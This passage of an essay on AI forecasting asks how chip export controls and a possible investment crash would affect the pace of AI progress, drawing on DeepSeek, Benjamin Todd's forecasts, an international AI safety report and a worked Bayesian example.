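Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, seemed to agree. He told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had a reason to complain about the ban because he wanted to buy more chips, but he also knew better than most people how far efficiency could replace chips.

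Some of DeepSeek's efficiency methods would be useful to any lab. Using only part of a model for each piece of text, for example, saves compute on every kind of chip. But researchers at Google, which had plenty of chips, developed that method years before the controls, so it didn't come from scarcity. DeepSeek's workaround for slow connections between chips probably did come from the shortage, but it is less useful to a lab whose chips have fast connections.

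A chip shortage could speed up frontier AI progress if it led one lab to a method that nobody else would have found soon. DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could use them on many more chips. But those labs already want more compute than they can get, which gives them a strong reason to look for savings themselves. The shortage in China probably led to some discoveries a few months earlier, but not to any that the leading labs would have missed for years.

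The effect on a lab that loses funding would be even weaker. Chinese labs could use the money they saved on chips to pay engineers to improve their methods. An American lab whose investors left would have less money for both chips and engineers.

### Forecasts of a crash

Modern AI has not yet gone through a large and lasting fall in investment, so the remaining evidence comes from forecasters. In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned on his blog that AI shares could crash. He thought a 50% fall might add a couple of years to his estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

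Todd pointed out that such falls are common. By his figures, Nvidia's shares lost 60% of their value in 2022. OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November and the much better GPT-4 the following March. The drop in Nvidia's shares had little visible effect on the most advanced models, but training a model cost much less in 2022, and AI companies needed to raise far less money from investors.

Other forecasters expect a crash to have at most modest effects. They argue that Google and other large companies could keep funding research with money from their main businesses, and that the American or Chinese government might fund it if private money ran out. They also think that companies founded to build human-level AI would keep trying with smaller budgets.

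One reader replied to Todd that AI depends on investment much more than most technologies do. The reader argued that compute and methods have improved exponentially because investment and the number of people joining the field have grown exponentially, and that a crash would break both trends. By contrast, the reader said, a crash would hardly have affected the iPhone, because Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

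Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute spending would slow AI a lot. But he said that companies have already paid for much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances might have attracted more investment. The reader was persuaded and no longer thought that lower investment and weaker AI would reinforce each other enough to slow progress greatly.

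Todd's answer is less reassuring in late 2026 than it would have been earlier. He acknowledged that the big cloud companies now spend much more relative to their revenue than they used to, and that much more of the investment now depends on debt. A data centre that is half built when its lender pulls out may never open, so some of the growth that looks certain could disappear. But the cloud companies kept to their plans through the sell-off in autumn 2026.

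A crash might also change what labs work on. *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that investors would demand profits, so labs would move staff from advanced research to products like customer-service agents. That is plausible for a lab in serious trouble. But Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter of 2026 without giving up research. Some products also help with research. Coding assistants spread quickly among software developers, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and AI labs use them to develop their next models.

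Bengio and colleagues treat investment as one of the main uncertainties about AI up to 2030. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. They think energy and chip production could support that growth until about 2030, but that companies may sharply cut spending if it fails to bring in revenue. Compute would then grow much more slowly, and progress would depend more on better methods. In the growth models, those methods would also improve more slowly.

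The report includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the scenario with the least progress, AI stalls soon after 2025, and a large drop in investment is one of several possible reasons. In another, progress continues more slowly, partly because investors see lower returns. Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and don't estimate how much of the slowdown lower investment would cause. Models have improved since the report came out in February 2026, so any stall would now start from a higher level.

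*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives one of the few numerical forecasts of lost compute. In the post's optimistic projection, models in 2031 will have 200 to 400 times as much compute as those in use when it appeared. If an AI bubble burst, they might have as little as a third of that. By the delay rule, a third as much compute would delay progress by seven to eight months, or about ten months if the number of researchers also fell to a third.

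That is much less than a couple of years. A single cut would cause a two-year delay only if labs lost more than 90% of both their compute and their staff and then grew at the old rate. A lasting slowdown could cause the same delay more easily. If progress ran at half its usual speed for four years, AI would end up two years behind.

### A crash as cause and as news

Todd said he would lengthen his estimate by a couple of years if he saw a crash, but he may not have meant that the crash itself would delay AI by that much. He gave two reasons for the change. A crash would leave AI companies with less money, which he thought might cause a modest delay. It might also be a sign that investors had lost confidence in how soon companies would find AI useful. That would be bad news about the technology, and it would lengthen his estimate even if no lab lost money.

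A simple example shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that current methods will lead to transformative AI in 5 years and a 20% chance that they will fall short, in which case it will take 15. The average is 7 years. Suppose also that AI shares have a 15% chance of crashing if the methods work and a 60% chance if they don't. After a crash, the probability that the methods fall short is:

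(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5

The average is now 10 years, so the forecaster has added three years even though the crash itself hasn't slowed AI progress. If the crash also reduced compute and staff to a third of what they would have been, the delay calculated from the growth models would add another ten months.

A war or a sharp rise in interest rates could bring down AI shares whether or not the methods work. After such a crash, the forecaster should add the ten months but leave the odds unchanged. If shares fell because new models had stopped improving, the forecaster should change the odds too. Many crashes would be somewhere between these two cases, because investors often disagree about why prices fell.

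Diversion is more like the war than like the disappointing models. When an investor sells AI shares on principle to fund housing, or a researcher leaves to work on new drugs, nobody learns much about whether AI methods work. Diversion can therefore slow AI only by taking away resources, so forecasts about crashes will usually exaggerate its effect, unless other investors take it as a warning and leave too.

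The AI winters mixed the two effects in the same way. Someone who saw funders abandon expert systems in 1988 would have been right to expect less from the technology, mostly because the programs had failed and only partly because they had lost their funding.

The two effects would also arrive at different times. A forecaster can revise an estimate on the day of a crash, but cancelled chip orders would not affect labs until the chips would have come into use, which might be a year or two later.
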